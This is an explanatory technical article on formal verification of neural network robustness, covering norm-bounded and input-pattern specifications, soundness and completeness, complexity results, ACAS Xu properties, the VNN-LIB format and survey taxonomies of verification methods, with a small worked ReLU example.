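# Classifying neural network verification methods by robustness specification and reasoning strategy

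## What does it mean to verify that a neural network is robust?

A neural network verifier takes a trained network and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in a stated set, which usually contains infinitely many inputs. The most studied property is robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same when its input changes a little. For example, altering a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign should not make the network classify it as something else. Full correctness is a less practical target. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, but one can state precisely that small changes to the picture should not change the answer.

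### Networks and adversarial examples

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by constants (its weights), adds another constant (its bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function in verification research is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active when this input is positive and inactive when it is negative. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification then treats them as known constants.

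An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but that the network classifies differently. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard camera image in which turning one pixel green changes the network's classification of a traffic light from red to green. Attack algorithms search for such inputs, often by following the gradient of the network's scores. Finding one proves that the network is not robust, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust, because a different search or other starting points might still find one.

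Ordinary testing has the same weakness. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks built as a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because their inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between any two tested points.

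### The formal problem and its three verdicts

A specification is a pair of conditions: a region X of inputs, and a requirement that the output must satisfy for every input in X. The region may consist of ranges chosen in advance, or of all points close to a given example. For robustness, the requirement is that the correct class keeps the highest score. The margin expresses this as a single number:

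margin(x) = score of the correct class at x − score of its strongest rival at x

The network is robust on X if margin(x) > 0 for every x in X. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) states the problem more generally, as the claim that every input in a set X gives an output in a set Y.

Verification can also be treated as an optimisation problem or as a search for a solution to a set of constraints, and each leads to different methods. The first approach finds the smallest margin over the region and checks that it is positive. The second looks for an input in the region with a margin of zero or less.

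A verifier can return three verdicts. "Proved" means the requirement holds throughout the region. "Violated" should come with a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the requirement, which anyone can check by running the network on it. "Unknown" means the method reached no conclusion or ran out of time. Reluplex, a tool by Katz and colleagues, produced all three outcomes on the aircraft networks. It proved that one network advises a strong right turn whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left. It found a counterexample to a property of a second network and timed out on a third.

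The labels that tools print can mislead newcomers because UNSAT is the good outcome. *Reluplex* and many later tools encode a violation as constraints and use a solver to check whether they can be satisfied. UNSAT means that no violation exists, and SAT means that the solver has found a counterexample. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the same convention in VNN-LIB, the standard file format for specifications.

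### A network small enough to verify by hand

The running example has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, so the region is a square. Its first layer is the same as in a worked example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang.

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- margin = 2.5 − h1 − h2

We can treat 2.5 as the score of the correct class and h1 + h2 as the score of the only other class. The network is robust on the square if h1 + h2 is below 2.5 at every point in the square. Each of the two ReLUs is either active or inactive, which gives four cases, and in each case h1 + h2 is linear in the inputs.

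| Sign of z1 | Sign of z2 | h1 + h2 | Upper limit in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0 | z2 ≥ 0 | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | z2 < 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| z1 < 0 | z2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| z1 < 0 | z2 < 0 | 0 | 0 |

So h1 + h2 never exceeds 2. It equals 2 along the edge x1 = 1, where the margin is 0.5. The margin is at least 0.5 everywhere else, so the network is robust on the square.

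Any upper bound on h1 + h2 below 2.5, such as 2.4, proves this, so a verifier does not need to find the exact maximum of 2. A method that could only establish an upper bound of 3 would have to return "unknown", even though the network is robust. Verification methods differ in how close their bound comes to 2 and in how much computation they use to find it.

The case analysis was necessary because both ReLUs are unstable on this region. Their inputs, z1 and z2, each range from −2 to 2, so either neuron may be active or inactive. A stable neuron is a ReLU whose input has the same sign over the whole region. If it is always active, it passes its input on, and if it is always inactive, it outputs zero. Either way it is linear and needs no case split. Suppose x1 ranges only from 0.5 to 1 and x2 only from −0.25 to 0.25. Then z1 and z2 both stay between 0.25 and 1.25, so both neurons are stable.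 The margin is 2.5 − 2·x1 throughout, which has its minimum of 0.5 at x1 = 1.

A small change to the example also shows how an attack can fail on a network that is not robust. If the constant is 1.95 instead of 2.5, the margin at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 is −0.05. But only about 1.3% of the square has a negative margin, and a hundred random test points all miss it about 28% of the time. A gradient-based attack can also fail, depending on where it starts. In the quarter of the square where both ReLUs are inactive, the margin is constant, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

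### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. Soundness alone is cheap, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. What matters in practice is how many true properties a sound method manages to prove. (These definitions assume exact arithmetic; rounding errors in floating-point computation are a separate difficulty.)

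In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) describe a trade-off between soundness, completeness and finishing in a reasonable time. Early tools tended to take too long. Later ones more often give up completeness, because networks have grown and wrongly declaring a network safe is worse than failing to confirm that a safe one is safe. These incomplete tools rely on a relaxation, a looser and simpler set of constraints that allows everything the network can do and possibly some things it cannot.

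The literature does not use these words uniformly, and a reader who moves between papers should check the definitions each time:

- Liu and colleagues call a solver sound if its "holds" verdicts are correct. Completeness, for them, requires that it never answers "unknown" and that its "violated" verdicts are correct. An incomplete solver in their scheme may thus return "violated" for a property that holds.
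- Katz and colleagues call their procedure sound only if both verdicts, SAT and UNSAT, are correct. Completeness means that some sequence of steps always leads to a verdict.
- Meng and colleagues define a complete verifier as one that raises no false alarms, even if it misses violations. They call a spurious counterexample a false negative in one passage and a false positive in another.
- Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, contrast formal verification with attacks and testing, which cannot guarantee the absence of errors, and call what verification adds "completeness". Most other authors would call that guarantee soundness.

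### Why the problem is hard

The table of sign cases does not scale, because every unstable ReLU can double the number of cases. Each of the aircraft networks has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2^300 cases, or roughly 10^90. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem itself is hard, not just this way of solving it, by showing how to turn 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a question about a ReLU network.

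A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so "not c" is 1 − c. If the three terms of a clause have values x, y and z, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z) equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 if all are 0, so a single ReLU can represent a clause. The outputs for n clauses add up to n exactly when every clause is satisfied. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether this sum can reach n would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

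But a network's inputs are real numbers, so a value of one half could count as partly true and partly false. Katz and colleagues added another gadget to keep each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange found that it failed because it also admitted the values in between. Their replacement, ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, which restores the proof.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the result, which places the problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a computer can check quickly. The original argument used the violating input itself as evidence, without showing that it could be written with a manageable number of digits. Instead, they used the active or inactive state of every ReLU. Fixing these states makes the network linear, so linear programming can find a violating input, if there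 is one, in polynomial time. The original claim that the problem is NP-complete was correct. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that this kind of evidence is a special case of a theorem about real addition that Sontag proved in 1985.

Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that the opposite question, whether the requirement holds for every input, is coNP-complete. A single input is enough to prove a violation, but nobody knows of an equally short proof of robustness that works for every robust network.

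### What hardness implies in practice

Unless P = NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network. Sälzer and Lange proved that verification remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any constant factor is NP-hard, so a fast incomplete method cannot guarantee a good bound in every case either.

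*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, even after small random changes to every weight and bias. The hard cases therefore do not all depend on artificially exact weights. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

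These results all concern the worst case, and verification is easier under some restrictions. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, Sälzer and Lange's argument gives a polynomial-time algorithm. The same reasoning suggests that only the number of unstable ReLUs needs to be bounded, because the stable ones need no guess. Low-dimensional inputs also help. A network with d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n neurons each has on the order of n^(k·d) linear regions, and a verifier can check them one by one. For the running example this gives 2^2 = 4, the four cases in the table. A 784-pixel image gives far too many regions to check, and Froese and colleagues showed that, under a common complexity assumption, no algorithm can do fundamentally better in general.

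Measured running times are far below the worst case. In the experiments of Katz and colleagues, fixing the state of about 10% of the ReLUs often determined all the others. Running time also depended heavily on the size of the region. Around one test point, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove robustness to changes of up to 0.01 in each input, and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for changes of up to 0.1. A larger region generally leaves fewer neurons stable.

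Current tools often finish much sooner. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports experiments with alpha,beta-CROWN, a complete verifier that splits a problem into cases and bounds each one (branch and bound). With a limit of 45 seconds per query, about 1% of the main robustness queries timed out on the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 5% on TaxiNet, a vision model for taxiing aircraft. Such rates depend on the networks and regions tested. Networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

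## How do input-pattern and norm-bounded specifications differ?

Every specification needs an input region, which people usually choose in one of two ways. A norm-bounded specification starts from an example, such as a picture in a test set, and covers every input within a distance epsilon (ε) of it. An input-pattern specification starts from a description, such as "the other aircraft is close and straight ahead", and covers every input whose values fall in the matching ranges. The square in the running example can be specified either way, because its preset ranges contain exactly the inputs within a distance of 1 of the point (0, 0), if distance means the larger of the changes in the two coordinates.

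### Measuring a change to an input

A perturbation is the list of changes to an input's values, and a norm measures its size as a single number. For example, if the brightness values of a picture's four pixels change by (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0), the four commonly used norms give four different sizes.

| Norm | How to compute it | Size of (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Count the entries that are not zero | 2 |
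| L1 | Add up the absolute values | 0.7 |
| L2 | Take the square root of the sum of the squares | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | Take the largest absolute value | 0.4 |

(Strictly, L0 is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same.)

The choice of norm matters more as the number of inputs grows. For a 784-pixel image and ε = 0.1, the L-infinity ball includes images in which every pixel has changed by 0.1. That change has an L2 norm of 2.8 and an L1 norm of 78.4, so it lies far outside the L2 and L1 balls with the same ε. The scale of the inputs matters too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes CIFAR-10 benchmarks with ε = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, which are two and eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale.

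L-infinity is the usual norm in robustness verification. Meng and colleagues link this to the fast gradient sign method, an early attack that shifts every pixel by the same amount ε. An L-infinity ball is also a box, with a separate range for each input value, and many verification methods handle boxes more easily than other shapes.

### Local robustness

A network is locally robust at an input x, for a chosen norm and ε, if

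for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖p ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x)

where ‖·‖p is the size under the Lp norm and class(x) is the class with the highest score at x.

This formula compares the network with its own answer at x, so a network that makes the same mistake throughout the ball satisfies it. The margin condition (margin > 0 everywhere in the region) rules this out because it uses the correct class. Certified accuracy counts only the test pictures whose correct answer provably holds throughout the ball, and it can be much lower than ordinary accuracy. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Ladner and colleagues list classifies 83.54% of test pictures correctly, but its certified accuracy for ε = 2/255 is 66.04%.

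In the running example, h1 + h2 reaches at most 2ε in the L-infinity ball of radius ε around (0, 0). The margin in that ball is at least 2.5 − 2ε, so the network is robust at (0, 0) for every ε below 1.25. On a larger network, a verifier can narrow down the largest safe radius by testing successive values of ε. Katz and colleagues did this for one of the aircraft networks and found that the largest safe radius at one test point was between 0.025 and 0.05.

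Someone still has to choose ε. Meng and colleagues point out that a proof for a very small ε may not reflect how robust the network is, while a very large ε includes inputs that the network should classify differently. Local robustness also covers only the neighbourhoods of the examples chosen for testing.

### Preset ranges: the ACAS Xu properties

The best-known input-pattern specifications are the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Each network takes five inputs and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is selected, the reverse of the usual convention. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

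Property 3 describes an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft.

| Input | Range in property 3 |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians (about 3.4° to either side) |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's heading | At least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite) |
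| Speed of the aircraft | At least 980 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | At least 960 feet per second |

Two aircraft in this region would meet in less than a second. The property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues checked this property on 42 of the networks, leaving out three for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation would last at least another minute. Reluplex proved it for all 42 in a total of 28,156 seconds, or nearly eight hours.

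This region is not centred on an example, and its dimensions have different units. An L-infinity ball in the original units would treat a change of 0.1 foot as equal to a change of 0.1 radian, almost 6°. Rescaling the inputs changes which inputs such a ball contains, and different copies of these networks use different scales. According to MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, the competition's versions need shifted and rescaled inputs and outputs.

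The output requirement also differs from that of robustness. Property 3 rules out one advisory but doesn't require the answer to stay the same, so a network could switch from "strong left" to "strong right" within the region and still satisfy it. An input violates property 3 only if it gives "clear of conflict" a score at or below all four of the others, whereas it violates robustness if even one rival class matches the correct class's score.

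Preset regions can be large, and some consist of separate pieces. Property 6 covers intruders at least 12,000 feet away on either side of the aircraft, which gives two separate boxes. Property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, covers every direction and heading at distances up to 60,760 feet.

The drawback of an input-pattern specification is that a person has to write it and may get it wrong. Under property 2, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it checked. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

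The ten properties remain a standard test. Ladner and colleagues describe 186 property-network pairs in the 2026 competition, each with a time limit of 116 seconds.

### What does "fixed input pattern" mean?

Meng and colleagues classify 39 verification methods partly by specification. They assign one or more Lp norms to 29 of the methods and label the other ten "fixed input pattern". They do not define the label, and their text suggests a meaning that doesn't fit those ten.

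The text uses "fixed pattern" for a regional perturbation, a set mark that an attacker adds to part of an input. Such a mark can serve as a Trojan trigger, which makes a tampered network give the answer the attacker wants. Meng and colleagues exclude these perturbations because verification is difficult without knowing the trigger's pattern, location and size, and because a proof against one trigger does not apply to another. If the label meant this, it would describe a problem outside their survey.

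The methods labeled "fixed input pattern" mostly check input sets chosen in advance. They include Reluplex, its successor Marabou, and NSVerify, the tool from *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017). Reachability analysis determines which outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs, and a property holds if none of those outputs is forbidden. The sensible reading of "fixed input pattern" is therefore an input region fixed in advance, and "input-pattern specification" has that meaning here.

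Even with this reading, the label is a poor guide to what a tool can do:

- Reluplex has the input-pattern label, but Katz and colleagues also used it to check L-infinity robustness at five points.
- NNV has the same label, but *NNV* (2020), the paper on that tool, lists robustness verification among its features.
- ReluVal and Neurify have only norm labels. Yet *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, the paper on Neurify, compares both with Reluplex on the ACAS Xu properties.

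The distinction is better for classifying properties than tools, because a verifier that accepts any box as its input region can handle both property 3 and an L-infinity ball.

### Regions that fit neither label well

A known Trojan trigger is a simple borderline case between the two kinds of specification. Pasting the trigger onto one picture gives a single input, and running the network once is enough to check it. Verification becomes useful when the rest of the picture may vary. The region is then a box in which the trigger's pixels have fixed values and every other pixel has a range, which may come from a norm ball around a picture.

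Camera motion is harder to describe with pixel ranges. The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Moving the camera along one axis traces a curve through the 5,376-dimensional space of the benchmark's small colour images. The benchmark replaces this curve with a box that spans each pixel's lowest to highest value during the movement. A proof for the box also covers the real views. But the box contains many pictures that no camera position produces, so a counterexample may not correspond to any real movement.

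The safeNLP benchmark covers two small classifiers, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one for medical queries. Each relevant sentence was reworded in several ways, and a language model turned every version into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning. The input region to verify is the smallest box in 30 dimensions that contains all of these embeddings. Like a norm ball, the box is built from examples, but its sides have different lengths and its centre need not be the embedding of any sentence.

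Most points in such a box don't correspond to any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call this the embedding gap in *NLP Verification*. They found that smaller ε-balls around sentences are easier to verify but contain fewer unseen sentences of the right kind. Boxes built from rewordings did better on both counts, but they can still include sentences that don't belong. When Casadio and colleagues had a language model rephrase a question about whether the listener was human, one result asked whether the listener enjoyed conversation. If the embedding of that sentence falls inside the box, a proof of robustness guarantees that the classifier wrongly gives it the same label as the original question.

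A generative model can also define the input region. The benchmark on real-world distribution shift connects a model that distorts handwritten digits to a digit classifier and treats the two as one network. The input region is a ball in the generative model's latent space, where a few numbers control the distortion (here a shear, or slant, of the digit). This is formally a norm-bounded specification for the combined network, but the generative model determines the region's shape in pixel space. The proof covers real distortions only to the extent that the generative model reproduces them.

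Some applications need several kinds of specification for the same network. Collins Aerospace proposed a benchmark with networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor readings. Its local robustness properties allow 2 to 16 inputs to change by 5% to 40%. Its "if-then" properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs lie in preset ranges.

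### Writing specifications in VNN-LIB

VNN-LIB files express both kinds of specification as constraints on inputs and outputs. In version 1.0, names beginning with X stand for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. For the running example, X0 and X1 are the two inputs, Y0 is the correct class's score of 2.5, and Y1 is the rival's score, h1 + h2. The query is:

```
(assert (>= X0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
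(assert (>= X1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X1 1.0))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

The operator comes first, so the last line means Y0 ≤ Y1, which is the violation the solver looks for. With more classes, a robustness query joins such comparisons with "or", because any one rival class may outscore the correct class. Property 3 joins its four comparisons with "and". The five lines above could come from either preset ranges or a ball around (0, 0).

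VNN-LIB 1.0 allowed only one network, with one input and one output, and benchmark authors had to work around these limits. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, for example, the permitted output depends on the input, so the authors added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer. VNN-LIB 1.0 also had no formal grammar, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools adopted mutually incompatible variants as a result.

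*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025. It has a formal grammar and a precise definition of what each query means. A query can now refer to several networks, to networks with several inputs or outputs, and to values in hidden layers. Whoever writes a query must also state the type of number involved, and can explicitly allow a solver to use exact real numbers instead of the rounded ones the deployed network uses. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version 2.0 specification. The tools could read most of them and used version 1.0 for the rest.

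### Global robustness and other comparisons between runs

Global robustness compares any two nearby inputs in a region, with no fixed example. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it for one output N of a network and a box X of inputs:

for every x and x′ in X with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, |N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ δ

The formula limits how much a score can change but doesn't require the class to stay the same. A classifier that predicts more than one class on X must have a decision boundary, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close. Requiring the same class for every nearby pair would therefore rule out every useful classifier.

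In the running example, X is the whole square, N is the margin, and ε = 0.1. Moving each input by up to 0.1 changes the margin by at most 0.2. For example, moving from (0.5, 0) to (0.6, 0) lowers it from 1.5 to 1.3. The smallest δ for which the network is globally robust is therefore 0.2.

Proving this requires two copies of the network, one for each input, and a way to relate them. Bounding the copies separately only shows that the margins differ by at most 2, since the margin ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 on the square. Fukuda and colleagues instead build on methods that track the difference between matching neurons in the two copies. Here z1 and z2 can each differ by at most 0.2 between the copies, and so can h1 and h2, so the margins differ by at most 0.4. This bound is much closer to the true maximum of 0.2, but it is still too large because h1 and h2 cannot both rise by 0.2 at once. The value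 of z1 changes most when the two input coordinates move in the same direction, and z2 when they move in opposite directions.

With version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, users had to merge the two copies of the network into one model before verification. The solver then could not share bounds between the copies, and the model it checked was not the one in use. Version 2.0 lets users declare a second network "equal-to" the first. This can also express monotonicity, which requires that a larger input never gives a smaller output. The "isomorphic-to" declaration covers networks with the same structure but different weights. A verifier can use it to check whether a network still behaves the same after retraining or quantisation (storing the weights with less precision).

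Global robustness is harder to prove than local robustness because the proof involves two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the input region is usually much larger. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks. Fukuda and colleagues tested their method on 817 problems from ACAS Xu and several image collections. It solved more of them than earlier approaches that split individual neurons, but it is still incomplete.

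## How have surveys classified the verification methods?

A specification states what a verifier has to prove, and surveys mostly classify verifiers by how they prove it. Meng and colleagues first classify a method by its reduction family, which is the kind of mathematical problem it turns the verification question into. They then classify it by its reasoning strategies, which are the techniques it uses to solve that problem. Adding the specification gives each method three labels.

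The scheme follows model checking, an older technique for verifying hardware and software. An engineer specifies a property and builds a mathematical model of the system, and a program exhaustively checks whether the model satisfies the property. Meng and colleagues apply the scheme to 39 works published from 2010 to 2021, all with robustness verification as a major contribution. They found these works through three earlier surveys and the papers that those works cite or use for comparison.

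### Six reduction families

A neuron's weighted sum is linear, so the families differ mostly in how they handle the activation function. In the running example, they handle h1 = ReLU(z1) as follows.

| Reduction family | What the method does | Treatment of h1 = ReLU(z1) |
|---|---|---|
| SAT/LP encoding (Boolean satisfiability or linear programming) | Writes the network and a violation as logical and linear constraints | Either z1 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0, or z1 > 0 and h1 = z1 |
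| MILP encoding (mixed-integer linear programming) | Replaces each "either ... or" with a variable that must be 0 or 1 | The variable selects the active or the inactive case |
| QCQP/SDP encoding (quadratic constraints, semidefinite programming) | Writes each ReLU as quadratic constraints | h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ z1 and h1·(h1 − z1) = 0 |
| Layerwise propagation | Computes the set of values that each layer can produce | The pairs (h1, h2) fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) |
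| Discretisation | Replaces the region with finitely many representative points | The method computes h1 at chosen points of the square |
| Abstract interpretation | Encloses the possible values in a simpler shape | With boxes, 0 ≤ h1 ≤ 2 whatever the value of h2 |

Meng and colleagues classify the three encodings as optimisation problems and the other three families as reachability problems. SAT/LP encoding is an optimisation problem only if the solver minimises the margin instead of just looking for a violation.

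### Five reasoning strategies

Each work belongs to one family but can use several strategies:

- Constraint reasoning passes the constraints to a solver, often an off-the-shelf program.
- Mathematical optimisation computes a bound on the margin numerically, often through a related "dual" problem that is easier to solve.
- Interval arithmetic computes each neuron's lowest and highest possible values from the ranges in the layer before it.
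- Linear approximation encloses the activation function between straight lines.
- Iterative refinement repeats an inconclusive analysis with more constraints, with smaller cases, or with several neurons considered together.

Reluplex, for example, is a well-known method with the input-pattern label, and it belongs to the SAT/LP family. It uses constraint reasoning, because its solver repairs violated ReLU constraints one at a time. It also uses iterative refinement, because it splits a ReLU into its two cases when the repairs keep failing.

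MIPVerify looks for the nearest adversarial example under the L1, L2 or L-infinity norm. It belongs to the MILP family and uses constraint reasoning. DeepPoly is classified under L-infinity and abstract interpretation. It bounds each neuron with two numbers and two linear expressions in the previous layer's neurons. Meng and colleagues say it uses interval arithmetic, linear approximation and iterative refinement.

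### Do the families differ by specification?

Counting the 39 works by family and specification gives the following table.

| Reduction family | Input-pattern | Norm-bounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT/LP encoding | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| MILP encoding | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| QCQP/SDP encoding | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Layerwise propagation | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Discretisation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Abstract interpretation | 1 | 5 | 6 |
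| Total | 10 | 29 | 39 |

Half of the input-pattern works use layerwise propagation, compared with about a sixth of the norm-bounded ones. No input-pattern work uses semidefinite programming. These counts are not enough to conclude that layerwise methods suit preset ranges or that semidefinite methods can't handle them.

The numbers are too small to support this. If someone assigned the ten input-pattern labels to the 39 works at random, none of the five semidefinite works would get the label about 21% of the time, and at least five layerwise works would get it about 6% of the time. The works also aren't independent. For example, Xiang is the first author of two of the five layerwise works with the input-pattern label.

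A more direct test is to check which input regions the methods accept. Liu and colleagues list these regions for 18 methods, all among the 39 works. Fourteen of the 18 have a norm label. Eleven of these accept any box, including one with sides of different lengths, or more general regions with flat faces. One of the eleven is Sherlock, which computes the range of a network's outputs and has only the L-infinity label. MaxSens and ExactReach accept the same kinds of region, yet MaxSens has a norm label and ExactReach has the input-pattern label.

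The other three methods, Duality, ConvDual and Certify, accept only boxes whose sides have equal length, which are the L-infinity balls. Even this restriction is easy to avoid by shifting and rescaling the inputs. Suppose that in the running example x1 ranges from 0 to 1 and x2 from −0.25 to 0.25. We can write x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·u1 and x2 = 0.25·u2, where u1 and u2 each range from −1 to 1. Then z1 = 0.5 + 0.5·u1 + 0.25·u2, which is an ordinary neuron with different weights and a bias. The new region is the L-infinity ball of radius 1 around (0, 0), so a method that accepts only such balls can verify the rewritten network.

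The labels also don't reliably record which benchmarks the authors chose, as Reluplex and ReluVal have already shown. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe further experiments that cross the line:

- BaB has only the L-infinity label, but its authors ran it on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. One variant solved as many properties as Reluplex in about a hundredth of the time.
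- RefineZono also has only the L-infinity label. On one hard ACAS Xu property, it divided the input region into 6,300 pieces and finished more than four times faster than Neurify.
- Planet has the input-pattern label, but its author also tested how much noise a digit classifier could tolerate. The hard cases timed out after four hours.

The pattern in the table probably reflects the fields the methods came from more than what the methods can do. Many of the input-pattern works began with control or aviation problems, where people already describe situations by ranges of named quantities. Scheibler and colleagues verified a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, and NSVerify grew out of work on systems with a network in a control loop. Several of the dual and semidefinite methods came from research on training robust image classifiers, where the usual region is a norm ball around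 an image.

### Similar methods in different families

The boundaries between families also affect the counts. NNV and nnenum both represent the values in a layer with star sets, which are linear transformations of regions with flat faces. Urban and Miné describe nnenum as an improved implementation of NNV's exact method, but Meng and colleagues assign NNV to layerwise propagation and nnenum to abstract interpretation. Moving nnenum to layerwise propagation would leave abstract interpretation with no input-pattern works.

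CROWN and DeepPoly are another closely related pair. Both bound an unstable ReLU with one line above and one line below, and *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) puts them in the same category. Meng and colleagues treat CROWN's lines as a strategy for solving a layerwise problem, but DeepPoly's lines as part of the model, though they acknowledge that some linear approximations are also abstractions. Their treatment of CROWN conflicts with their description of layerwise propagation as a faithful simulation of the network, which is true of ExactReach but not of a method that replaces each ReLU with two lines.

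Tools that combine techniques fit even less well. Meng and colleagues place RefineZono in the MILP family but describe it as a mixture of abstract interpretation and MILP solving. MIPVerify has no mark for interval arithmetic, although it uses interval arithmetic to identify stable ReLUs before trying more computationally demanding methods. The text lists Planet among the tools that split ReLUs into cases, but its table entry has no mark for iterative refinement.

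Methods in different families also use the same solvers. Of the 18 works whose solvers Meng and colleagues list, ten use the commercial solver Gurobi. Six of these belong to the MILP family, two to layerwise propagation, one to abstract interpretation and one to SAT/LP encoding.

Separating the encoding from the solution is still useful because it makes clear, for example, that a better MILP solver can speed up an existing tool without changing how the tool encodes the network. But the three labels don't indicate whether a method is complete, how tight its bounds are, or how large a network it can handle.

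### Reachability, optimisation and search

Liu and colleagues distinguish three basic activities. Reachability methods compute the outputs that an input region can produce. Optimisation methods treat the network as constraints and look for a violation. Search methods explore separate cases. Because search is usually combined with reachability or optimisation, they use five categories: reachability, primal optimisation, dual optimisation, search with reachability, and search with optimisation.

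Primal methods, such as MIPVerify, keep the network as constraints. Dual methods move most of the difficulty from the constraints into the objective, usually after a relaxation. This distinction separates methods that Meng and colleagues group together. They classify both ConvDual and Reluplex as SAT/LP encoding, but ConvDual computes a bound from a dual problem, while Reluplex searches through ReLU cases.

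The scheme also distinguishes between methods that return a counterexample, the largest safe perturbation, or the set of reachable outputs. NSVerify and MIPVerify use similar encodings, but NSVerify checks whether a counterexample exists, while MIPVerify computes the distance to the nearest one. Checking a preset range requires NSVerify's kind of result, but someone measuring robustness around an image may prefer MIPVerify's.

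"Search" is the least precise of the three terms. It covers ReluVal, which repeatedly halves the input region, and Reluplex, which tries active and inactive cases for individual ReLUs. Fast-Lin also has the label, but because it tries successive radii to find the largest one it can prove safe. MIPVerify does not have the label, although its MILP solver also explores cases internally. The label therefore depends partly on whether the verifier or an outside solver does the searching.

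The categories don't separate complete methods from incomplete ones either. Primal optimisation includes both MIPVerify, which is complete, and ILP, which is not. ILP keeps every ReLU in the state it has at the example, so it examines only one linear piece of the network and can miss a counterexample on another. Liu and colleagues record completeness in a separate column.

### Completeness as the first division

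Li and colleagues first divide verification methods into complete and incomplete ones. In their scheme, a verifier answers "verified" or "not verified", and it is complete if "not verified" always means that a counterexample exists.

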